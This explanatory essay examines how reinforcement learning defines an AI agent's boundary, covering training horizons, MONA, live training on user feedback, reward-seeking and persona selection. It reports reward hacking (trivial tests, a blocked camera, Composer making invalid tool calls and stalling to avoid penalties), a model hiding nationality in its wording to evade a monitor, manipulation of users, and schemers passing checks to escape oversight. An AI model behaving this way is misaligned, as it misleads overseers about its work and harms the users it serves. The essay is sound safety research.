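This assumes that an attempt reaches the trainer as one continuous record. It does when the training software runs the agent's loop itself, but developers increasingly train a model inside the harness that customers will use. He et al. call this practice "harnessed agentic RL".

The harness runs as a separate program and sends its model calls to a proxy, a server that forwards them to the model in training and keeps a copy. The trainer gets a list of pairs, each a prompt and the model's reply. It has no record of what the harness did between calls, including how it chose the contents of the next prompt. Polar works the same way, so it can train a model inside a commercial harness whose code only the company can read.

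The policy gradient doesn't depend on the probabilities of the harness's responses, so training can proceed without them. He et al. trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 tasks, raising its score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4%. But the trainer now has to work out which calls form one sequence.

The training software could treat every call as a separate sample, a string of tokens that it processes as a unit. This is accurate but slow, because each prompt repeats most of the one before. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, three training steps took 189.5 minutes with separate calls and 35.2 minutes when the software merged calls where it could. Giving every separate sample the attempt's reward also led to significant reward hacking, which Xu and colleagues attribute to noisy credit assignment.

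Agent Lightning merges two calls only if the second prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the first prompt and reply. This test often fails even when the text hasn't changed, because the harness stores text, not tokens. The software converts the text into tokens again for each call, and the same text can be split in more than one way. In He and colleagues' example, the model writes "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but in the next prompt the word is split into "hav" and "ing". The token sequences no longer match, so the trainer has to start a new sample. They also stop matching when software repairs a badly formatted tool command before passing it on.

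A trainer could put the original tokens back into the later prompt. He et al. report that the frameworks AReaL and verl Uni-Agent do this. They object that the trainer then evaluates the next reply in a context the model never received. They list Polar among the frameworks that don't do this, although the merging rule in Polar's paper also keeps the tokens the model originally wrote.

The harness can also split an attempt into several samples. When it replaces a long history with a summary, the next prompt no longer continues the previous one, so an attempt with K summaries becomes K + 1 samples, as in *ReSum* (2025), a method for training search agents. Each sub-agent also starts a separate history. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples.

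### Counting attempts or counting samples

Splitting can cause problems because GRPO compares each reward with an average, and the trainer has to choose which rewards to include in that average.

He et al. give a minimal example with two attempts at the same task. The successful attempt earns a reward of 1 and the failed attempt earns 0. The successful attempt splits into three samples, each of which inherits the reward of 1, while the failed attempt remains a single sample. The baseline is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 when averaged over attempts and (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4 when averaged over samples.

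If the baseline is averaged over attempts, the rewards differ from it by +1/2 and −1/2. The standard deviation is 1/2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If it is averaged over samples, the differences are +1/4 and −3/4 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is +0.58 for each successful sample and −1.73 for the failed one. The model's actions and the test results are the same in both cases. If the split came from retokenization, the way a word was divided into tokens has changed how strongly training discourages the failure.

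He and colleagues report that verl Uni-Agent and Polar count attempts, while the frameworks AReaL and slime count samples. They consider counting attempts more principled because retokenization and the harness's internal housekeeping should not change the baseline for a whole group. Agent Lightning also counts attempts.

A second distortion enters when the trainer averages the loss, the quantity whose gradient updates the weights, over the batch. He and colleagues compare three rules on a batch in which attempt A has samples of 50 and 100 tokens, attempt B has three samples of 30 tokens, and attempt C has one sample of 40. If every token has the same loss, the attempts contribute these shares of the total:

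| The trainer averages over | Attempt A | Attempt B | Attempt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| Samples | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Attempts | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Averaging over samples gives B half of the update because B was split into the most samples. Averaging over tokens is unaffected by the splits but gives long attempts more weight, and He and colleagues found that many long failures in one batch could make training unstable. They prefer to average over attempts, a rule they take from slime. *ReSum* averages over samples.

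The two choices also interact. In the case of the two attempts, suppose that all four samples are equally long. Multiplying each attempt's advantage by its share of the loss gives its total weight in the update:

| Baseline counts | Loss averages over | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Attempts | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Attempts | Samples | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Samples | Samples | +0.43 | −0.43 |
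| Samples | Attempts | +0.29 | −0.87 |

The weights balance when both steps count the same thing, so correcting only one step can make the weights less balanced. If He and colleagues' two descriptions of slime apply to the same training run, that run has the combination in the last row.

Their own experiment fits this pattern. A coding agent trained with a sample-level baseline and a loss averaged over tokens reached 35.0% on held-out tasks. Switching only the baseline to the attempt level lowered the best score to 33.1%, and changing the loss as well raised it to 38.2%. With about 400 held-out tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

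Equal weights do not solve the credit problem, however. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that decides when to summarize its work and start a fresh context. It scored 60.4% on 185 BrowseComp questions before reinforcement learning. Training on all the samples from each attempt lowered the score to 51.7%, and the agent almost stopped summarizing. Giving every attempt the same total weight brought the score back only to 57.8%. Training on just the last sample of each attempt raised it to 65.2%.

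Ma and colleagues explain that an attempt may succeed only because its last summary omitted misleading evidence, so rewarding the earlier searches would reinforce the wrong behavior. Their solution works, but it leaves every sample that ends in a summary out of training, so the reward never directly trains the model on the summaries it writes.

### The policy over an attempt as the agent

The policy over whole attempts is a better match for what the tests score than a file of weights. Experimental evidence also suggests that training improves something that exists only at this level. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model with GRPO and tracked both its reward for complete attempts and the quality of its single steps. On a programming task with several rounds of feedback, the reward for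 complete attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of the steps fell by 0.097.

Zhu and colleagues then put the original and trained models in identical situations. The trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of them. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, the trained model chose the better step in 67.3% of cases. It also completed 38.5% of these attempts, against 22.9% for the original model. Training had mainly taught it to recover from errors, so someone who looked at its replies one at a time could easily conclude that it had learned nothing.

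Engineers partly decide what counts as an attempt. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, starts some attempts in the middle of earlier ones. A reviewer diagnoses what went wrong and guides the new continuation. The trainer then removes the diagnosis from the context so that the model learns to make the correction unaided. The resulting trajectory begins where the reviewer stepped in and consists of actions the policy would not have produced alone. Developers also influence when an attempt ends by limiting the number of turns. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the trained model's lead shrank under tight limits and disappeared or reversed on some tasks.

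A defender of this boundary can answer that samples are bookkeeping, while the attempt itself runs from the bug report to the verdict. One agent does not become three because "having" was retokenized as "hav" and "ing". This answer works well for retokenization, and it is essentially He and colleagues' reason for counting attempts. It is less convincing for *Traverse*, where the tests score the whole attempt but training deliberately reinforces only its last part. It also doesn't settle how to treat sub-agents, whose work may be part of the policy's own trajectory or, as with the frozen sub-agents in Kimi K2.5, part of the environment.

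A more basic problem is that how an attempt goes depends on the harness and tools as well as the weights. With the same weights, the untrained model in Xu and colleagues' tests solved far fewer bugs in Codex than in Qwen Code. If the agent is the policy's behaviour over whole attempts, these were two agents, and they differed partly because of the harness. If the agent is only the rule that leads from a context to a reply, it was the same agent in both harnesses, but the tests scored it together with its harness and tools.

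## How far ahead in time training optimizes

The policy gradient for the date-parser bug depends only on what happens between the bug report and the test result. It doesn't change if the patch breaks another program next month, or if a note the model left saves the next session an hour. So anyone who uses training to define the agent's boundary also has to ask where that boundary lies in time.

The usual setting for this is the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks later rewards. An action followed by rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on gets credit for

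r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

With γ = 1, every action before a passed test gets full credit for it, as in GRPO. With γ = 0.9, a command the model gave ten turns earlier gets 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the credit. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and training is myopic. Myopic training would not work for the date-parser task as it stands, because the only reward comes when the model submits its patch, so the searching and editing would get no credit.

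The sum also stops at the end of the episode, whatever the value of γ. But the period that training optimizes over may not end where the designers intend.

### The planned episode and the incentivized episode

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that designers reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training actively pushes the model to care about the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, nothing that happens in August can affect an update, so the incentivized episode is at most six months long. It may be far shorter, and finding its length requires examining the training process closely.

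A notes file that survives from one training attempt to the next lets the model's actions in one attempt affect its success in the next. Suppose that writing a note uses up turns and lowers the chance of fixing the present bug from 0.50 to 0.48, but raises the chance of fixing the next one from 0.50 to 0.60. If the trainer credits each attempt only with its own result, writing a note changes the expected number of credited fixes by −0.02, so the model learns to write notes less often. If the trainer credits the note with both results, the change is +0.08, so the model learns to write notes more often.

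The definition covers the period over which training puts pressure on the model, but the goal the model learns can extend beyond that period. Carlsmith describes a model that is rewarded for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal may earn just as much reward within the ten minutes. The incentivized episode also doesn't extend to long-term effects that a supervisor predicts and rewards immediately, because the update depends on the prediction and not on the effects themselves.

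A reader commenting on *Two concepts of an "episode"*, the online version of this passage, objects that the concept is confused and that some of Carlsmith's conclusions about longer-term goals do not follow from it. Carlsmith concedes that a precise definition is tricky. The core of the idea is still usable, because one can ask which later events can change the update in any training set-up.

### A game against one's own past

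*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies that question in a very small learner. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender that predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The incentive to change the users is hidden if even a learner with unlimited capacity and experience would not pick up that behaviour more often than chance.

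Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, without seeing what it did before, and its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting raises the current reward by 1/2. It also puts the learner in the upper row at the next step, which lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor γ, defecting changes the total reward by 1/2 − γ, so it raises the total only when γ is below 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner working as intended should defect.

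That setting can reverse the direction of the gradient. The policy has a single weight, which sets the probability p of defecting through the same S-shaped function as in the earlier example of running the tests. If we hold the previous move fixed, the expected reward rises by half of any increase in p, so the gradient with respect to the weight is p(1 − p)/2. If we let the previous move follow the same policy, the average reward is −p/2 and the gradient is −p(1 − p)/2. The payoffs and the policy are the same in both cases, and the sign changes only because the second gradient counts a move's effect on the next step.

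REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, treats the previous move as fixed when the discount factor γ is 0. In the experiments, it learned to defect, and the incentive to cooperate almost always stayed hidden.

### Selection from outside the gradient

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a slower selection process that works on the results of ordinary training. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, after every interval of T steps, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. It then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of the interval. The payoffs stayed the same, and each learner's own updates still used γ = 0.

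Large populations now often learned to cooperate. Cooperation became more common as populations grew, because a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. It also became more common with shorter intervals between selection steps, which gave the outer loop more chances to copy that learner. Each gradient step still pushed towards defection, but the selection step favoured learners that had cooperated with their future selves.

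Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The outer loop may optimize over a longer time, since it compares learners after several steps have had their effects. But this cannot explain why cooperation also appeared when T was 1. They suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between a learner's successive actions. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table.

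They tested each mechanism separately. To isolate the effect of the longer horizon, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the summed reward of the last T steps. With this loop, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

To isolate the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. With γ = 0, the estimate is the average reward the action has earned so far. The learner chose the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. If both rows of the table were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But a learner that seldom changes its move mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, so its estimate for cooperation can be as high as its estimate for defection.

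In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learner cooperated most of the time, and cooperation also persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The learner had a favourable start, with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and an initial state of "cooperated". Without some such help, it always learned to defect, so this control shows that the correlation can sustain cooperation, but not that Q-learning commonly leads to it.

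The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners around a set of parallel copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperation no longer improves its own standing. Swapping reduced cooperation to close to the level without an outer loop, although with ten learners and T = 1 it still reached 20% in some cases. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. In a related test, a predictor could make one target easier to predict by giving a worse prediction of another. Again, plain training passed, population-based training often failed, and swapping helped.

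Context swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender, where showing a type of article increased users' interest in it and affected which types of user kept coming back. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster and shifted their interests further. It caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was low. Context swapping had no significant effect on these changes, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment become different from one another, and the best recommendations for one group of users may be wrong for another.

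These are toy learners, and the cooperation experiment trained a single number. Carlsmith also expects that outer loops will often apply much weaker pressure than gradient descent. Still, the experiment shows that training can favour cooperation even when a reader who inspected only the reward, the discount factor and the gradient would conclude that it could not.

The same could happen with coding agents. Suppose a developer trains 20 copies of the bug-fixing model, each with its own lasting notes file, and every week keeps the copies that fixed the most bugs on the last day. The gradient may discourage writing notes, as in the calculation above, while the weekly selection favours copies that write useful ones. Optimization then spans more than one attempt, though whether the selection process is itself part of the agent is a further question.

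### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using a short horizon as a safety measure. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. It focuses on hacks that need two or more steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. Such plans can be hard for a human to spot.

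Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each action only on its own reward, r = r_I + r_A, where r_I is the immediate reward from the task and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the date-parser example, the overseer could approve of searching for the parser because it looks like a sensible way to find the bug. The test result 30 turns later would not affect the update for that search. MONA excludes that result deliberately, whereas turn-level credit methods try to trace it back to each turn.

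Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their model of training, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has no incentive to control anything beyond the current step. They tested this in three environments, where ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in how far back a reward could reinforce earlier actions.

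In the environment closest to the date-parser example, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those tests. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass, so it earned a high measured reward but did poorly on good hidden tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

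In the loan environment, a model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide the information in its wording, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality label, its performance dropped sharply. The change didn't affect the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

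The MONA experiments tested longer plans in Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can collect the reward twice. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the optimization horizon lengthened. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data for a neural-network version. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA led to hacking in 0.0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

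MONA can remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep agents from discovering it. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up post, reports a Camera Dropbox experiment in which training started from a policy that already blocked the camera, and MONA removed the behaviour.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and based approval on how well its decision turned out. Each update was still myopic, but the reward depended on the later outcome, so the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and the frozen model acted on it. A discount factor of 0 therefore shows very little about how far ahead training optimizes unless we also know how the immediate reward was calculated.

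Learning an overseer is also difficult. Heath replaced the ideal approval signal in Camera Dropbox with trained classifiers. In the best run, the agent did no observed hacking, but it did what it should in only 11.9% of cases. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may have needed more training.

Even with better training, MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training, because it cannot learn from long-term successes that the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that experts first took for a mistake. They do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take one step, such as code that just returns the expected test answers. And a model may still carry out long plans that it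 learned elsewhere, because MONA removes an incentive for them but does not block them.

MONA separates how far ahead an agent acts from how far ahead training optimizes it. An agent with a good overseer can work sensibly towards a patch 30 turns away even though no training update depends on what happens after the current turn. The foresight comes from the overseer, who is outside the agent on every reading of the boundary considered so far.

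### Updating from live use

In both sets of experiments, training ends at a clear point. Carlsmith's analysis instead assumes that after release, developers will keep sampling users' interactions, assigning rewards to them and updating the weights. The developers of at least one large coding product now do this.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on customers' use of it. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then checks the new version for regressions on its test suites and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the training data come from the weights being updated or from nearly identical ones.

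Composer is trained on live use because users, unlike computers, are hard to simulate. In live training, the environment includes the person who reads the patch and accepts it, complains or asks for something else. Composer usually gets this feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In a comparison on live users, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The post describes the reward only in outline, but part of it depends on the model's edits.

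Composer learned to exploit this. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to avoid the negative reward by making an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail. Excluding attempts with technical failures makes sense only if the model cannot cause those failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor fixed both problems by counting invalid calls as failures and changing the reward for edits.

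Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because they are trying to get things done. This is persuasive for faults that users notice quickly. But suppose Composer repairs the date parser for empty strings and breaks it for 29 February. The user accepts the patch in June, Composer gets a good reward, and the failure appears in the next leap year. Training no longer has an end date, so the incentivized episode is limited instead by how long the company waits before it turns a user's response into a reward, and by whether it ever connects a later failure to the edit that caused it. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent and more informative as agents work for hours at a time and users judge complete results.

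Other research uses even shorter spans. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) learns from whatever follows each action, which can be a user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message. It compares the model's original response with what the model would have done if it had already seen that message, then trains the model towards the latter. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also learns from the next message, but warns that one message may call for several changes that apply in different conditions, or may give no reliable reason to change anything. For example, a user's reply of "use UTC" might be right only for the current repository.

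*CLaaS* (2026) learns from complete live attempts, which it collects behind an ordinary chat interface so that the user's harness doesn't have to change. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues for such systems on the grounds that an imperfect agent gives up performance indefinitely if it receives rewards after release but does not learn from them.

An agent can also learn after release without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights gets feedback at the end of each task and keeps what it learns in a memory. The feedback may be just a customer's confirmation that a problem is solved, or it may include the right answer. Someone who identifies the agent with its weights would say that it has stopped learning, even though its users may see it improve every week.

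When the reward depends on users' reactions, a model can earn it by changing the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on simulated users' feedback could produce harmful behaviour, including manipulation. When the models could reason privately, their reasoning mostly justified the actions that training had rewarded. A model that flatters a user to get a good rating in the same conversation is responding to ordinary pressure within the incentivized episode.

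A gradient that uses only the next hour's feedback would not reward a model for slowly making users easier to please over several months. But companies also compare versions on live users and keep the better one. If each user stayed with one version for months before the comparison, a version that had made its users less demanding could win, just as cooperative learners won in Krueger and colleagues' populations. Cursor does not report anything of this kind. Companies could move users between versions, which would be a form of context swapping, but this might fail for the same reason as in the news simulation once the groups of users had come to differ.

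Live updating also makes safety evaluations go out of date sooner. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that later updates change the same weights that store a model's safety training, so learning from use could gradually overwrite that training. Cursor's checks before each release are a reasonable response, but they can catch only the changes that its test suites measure.

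## Patterns and personas within one set of weights

Every candidate for the agent so far has included at least a whole set of weights. But one set of weights contains many habits, and a training step strengthens some and weakens others. The date-parser agent might have one habit of reading a function before editing it, and another of adding a special case for whatever input a test uses. Perhaps training selects these habits rather than the network that contains them.

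### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known argument for looking at this smaller scale in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that this computation need not be about reward. Turner imagines an AI that gets reward when it puts trash in a trash can. At that moment its network is probably processing the trash, the can and the movement of its arm, so the update strengthens those computations. Even if the AI later discovers that a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never reinforced a decision made for the sake of reward.

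Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Such a coding agent would change its recorded score to 1 rather than repair a date parser.

Training favours models that get high reward, but Turner replies that it equally favours anything that always accompanies reward. If attempts earn reward only when they fix the bug, a pattern that aims to fix bugs does as well as one that aims at reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people do not generally make that their goal. Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods, which include the one that trains the date-parser agent.

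The strongest reply, from a comment on the essay, is that the two patterns score equally only if the reward is perfect. Suppose 5% of training tasks include a faulty test, such as one that requires the parser to accept 30 February. Both patterns pass 60% of the other tasks. The pattern that aims at correct code fails every task with a faulty test, so it passes 57% overall. The pattern that aims at reward writes whatever passes the test, so it passes 60% of those tasks too. This difference can lead gradient descent to favor the pattern that aims at reward.

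Turner answers that training can reinforce only what the model tries. If the model never writes code that it represents as wrong, it never receives the extra reward. This answer works well for a model that starts out with no idea of reward, but language models have read about reward. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner concedes this and considers reward optimization more likely than Turner did in 2022. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce reward optimization spontaneously, and classes most observed reward hacking as finding unintended solutions, such as hard-coding test answers, rather than trying to control the reward signal.

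Whether a network tracks reward also depends on its memory. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull left and keeps pulling left after the reward moves to the right lever. A network that receives its history of rewards, and has trained through many such switches, can learn to change levers after a few failures, even with frozen weights. In that case, the policy gradient has produced a policy that tracks reward. A coding agent that sees test results during an attempt is closer to the second network.

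A simple model shows when reasoning about reward might spread. Let p be the share of attempts in which the agent reasons about what the grader wants, and let s and l be its success rates with and without that reasoning. As in the earlier example of running the tests, the pressure on p is p(1 − p)(s − l). With s = 0.6 and l = 0.5, the pressure is 0.025 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.01. A rare pattern therefore grows slowly, and improvements in ordinary skill may raise l to match s before the pattern becomes common. Training on many kinds of task can change this, because reasoning about graders may carry over between tasks, while a task-specific skill such as knowledge of date parsers does not.

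### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this growth in real models. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The "grader gap" is how often the first copy writes comprehensions minus how often the second does. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero.

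They applied this to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small. To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

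In one case, a late checkpoint received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray note showing that the grader rewarded even ones. It answered 4. This choice fits Turner's definition in seeking reward without completing the task, but the definition also requires such choices to be reliable. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen patterns that track the grader, but they do not establish that reward becomes the model's final goal. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

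### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model puts both sides of this dispute into one framework. Its unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that influences actions, perhaps only in some contexts. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads to the pattern being selected. In principle, researchers could measure a pattern's influence by removing it, for example by setting some weights to zero, and checking how much the probabilities of the network's actions change.

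The model draws the process as a causal graph. For a coding agent, the main path is:

pattern → actions → passed tests → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

In the case of the faulty test about 30 February, the pattern "make the failing test pass" leads the agent to add a special case for that date. The test then passes, which raises the reward. The training update makes those actions more probable and so strengthens the computation behind them. If this happens often enough, the pattern still has influence when the company releases the model.

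Other motivations would have led to the same special case. A fitness-seeker, in the model's terms, aims at reward or at influence after release. A schemer seeks influence after release only as a means to something else, such as long-term power. A third possibility is a patchwork of narrow habits, such as "make the failing test pass", that together earn high reward. All three could behave identically in training and differently later. The patchwork might do nothing unusual in a repository without tests, while the schemer might look for ways to escape oversight.

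The pattern that developers want, "write correct date code", is at a disadvantage in this graph whenever a test is wrong. Training could still produce it, because training rarely optimizes behaviour fully and pretraining may make this pattern common from the start. Developers also select among finished models. Discarding models that fail separate checks may remove crude reward-seekers, but a schemer has a reason to pass those checks.

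The model's author later stressed that it leaves out a lot, above all reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motivations. The author also expects culture to shape motivations once AI systems have better memory and communication, so their motivations would keep changing after release. A goal that no gradient step had put in the weights could then persist and spread through an agent's notes file.

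Another weakness of using cognitive patterns to draw a boundary is that motivation is defined so broadly that any behaviour can be described as a collection of motivations, each active in one context. This flexibility is useful for comparing predictions, but it gives no way to count the patterns in a network or tell where one ends.

### Characters as the unit of selection

A character is a larger and more familiar unit. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from Anthropic, that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, when it predicts text by and about people, fictional figures and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with it. The Assistant in this sense is distinct from both the network and the product.

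This gives a rule for predicting how a training example will change the Assistant. If training makes a certain reply to a request more probable, we should ask what sort of character would reply that way and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. The rule makes sense of an otherwise puzzling result.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws with no explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

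When the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class, the same answers did not have a similar effect. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent the model perceives behind the code matters, as well as the code itself. The persona view explains this easily, because someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, while someone who writes them for a class is being helpful.

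*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and identifies a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues note that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. *Persona Features* also found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so the effect is not limited to models trained to imitate written examples.

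### The same behaviour under a different instruction

If the apparent character matters this much, developers should be able to change what a model learns without changing the behaviour they train. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*. During training, they added an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, and afterwards they left the instruction out.

The simplest experiment trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both traits. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. In the insecure-code experiment, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. Telling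 the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched instruction that left out the error did not.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a test closer to the date-parser example. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on programming solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. During training, they included an instruction to write code that works only on that test. When they later removed the instruction, the model hard-coded less and solved more problems correctly than if it had been trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than before training, even though every training example was a hack.

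The policy gradient may partly explain this. For a choice between two actions, the gradient of log π is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the action taken. If a model hard-codes an answer with probability 0.05 under ordinary instructions, an example of hard-coding gives a gradient of 0.95. If the added instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the gradient is only 0.1. Tan and colleagues similarly propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. The calculation explains why the update is smaller, but not why its effects should depend on the instruction.

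As this explanation predicts, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four experiments. Testing instructions this way did not help with the 7-billion-weight model, because none of them made it hack. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the intended trait. Small changes in wording can matter too. In an experiment on flattery, an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct became much less effective when its first word was changed from "Behave" to "Respond".

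Both inoculation papers used supervised fine-tuning, and Wichers and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Even so, the results seriously undermine attempts to infer an agent's goals from the behaviour that training reinforced. Training on the same code can make a model malicious or teach it to follow instructions, depending on the text around the code. For a coding agent, the harness supplies much of that text.

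The harness also affects which traits appear after training. Tan and colleagues found that broad misalignment became less common under ordinary instructions in a model they had inoculated, but that a system prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring it out.

### Who acts, the character or the network

Suppose the persona view is right about these experiments. It is still unclear whether the network only runs the Assistant or also has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views and are unsure which is right:

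| View | What there is besides the Assistant | Is it enough to understand the Assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A neutral simulator with no goals | Yes |
| Router | A simple mechanism that selects a character | Not always |
| Actor | Another human-like character playing the part | Only if the actor plays it faithfully |
| Narrative | A story that may take the Assistant somewhere it did not intend to go | No |
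| Shoggoth | An alien agent that uses the Assistant as a mask | No |

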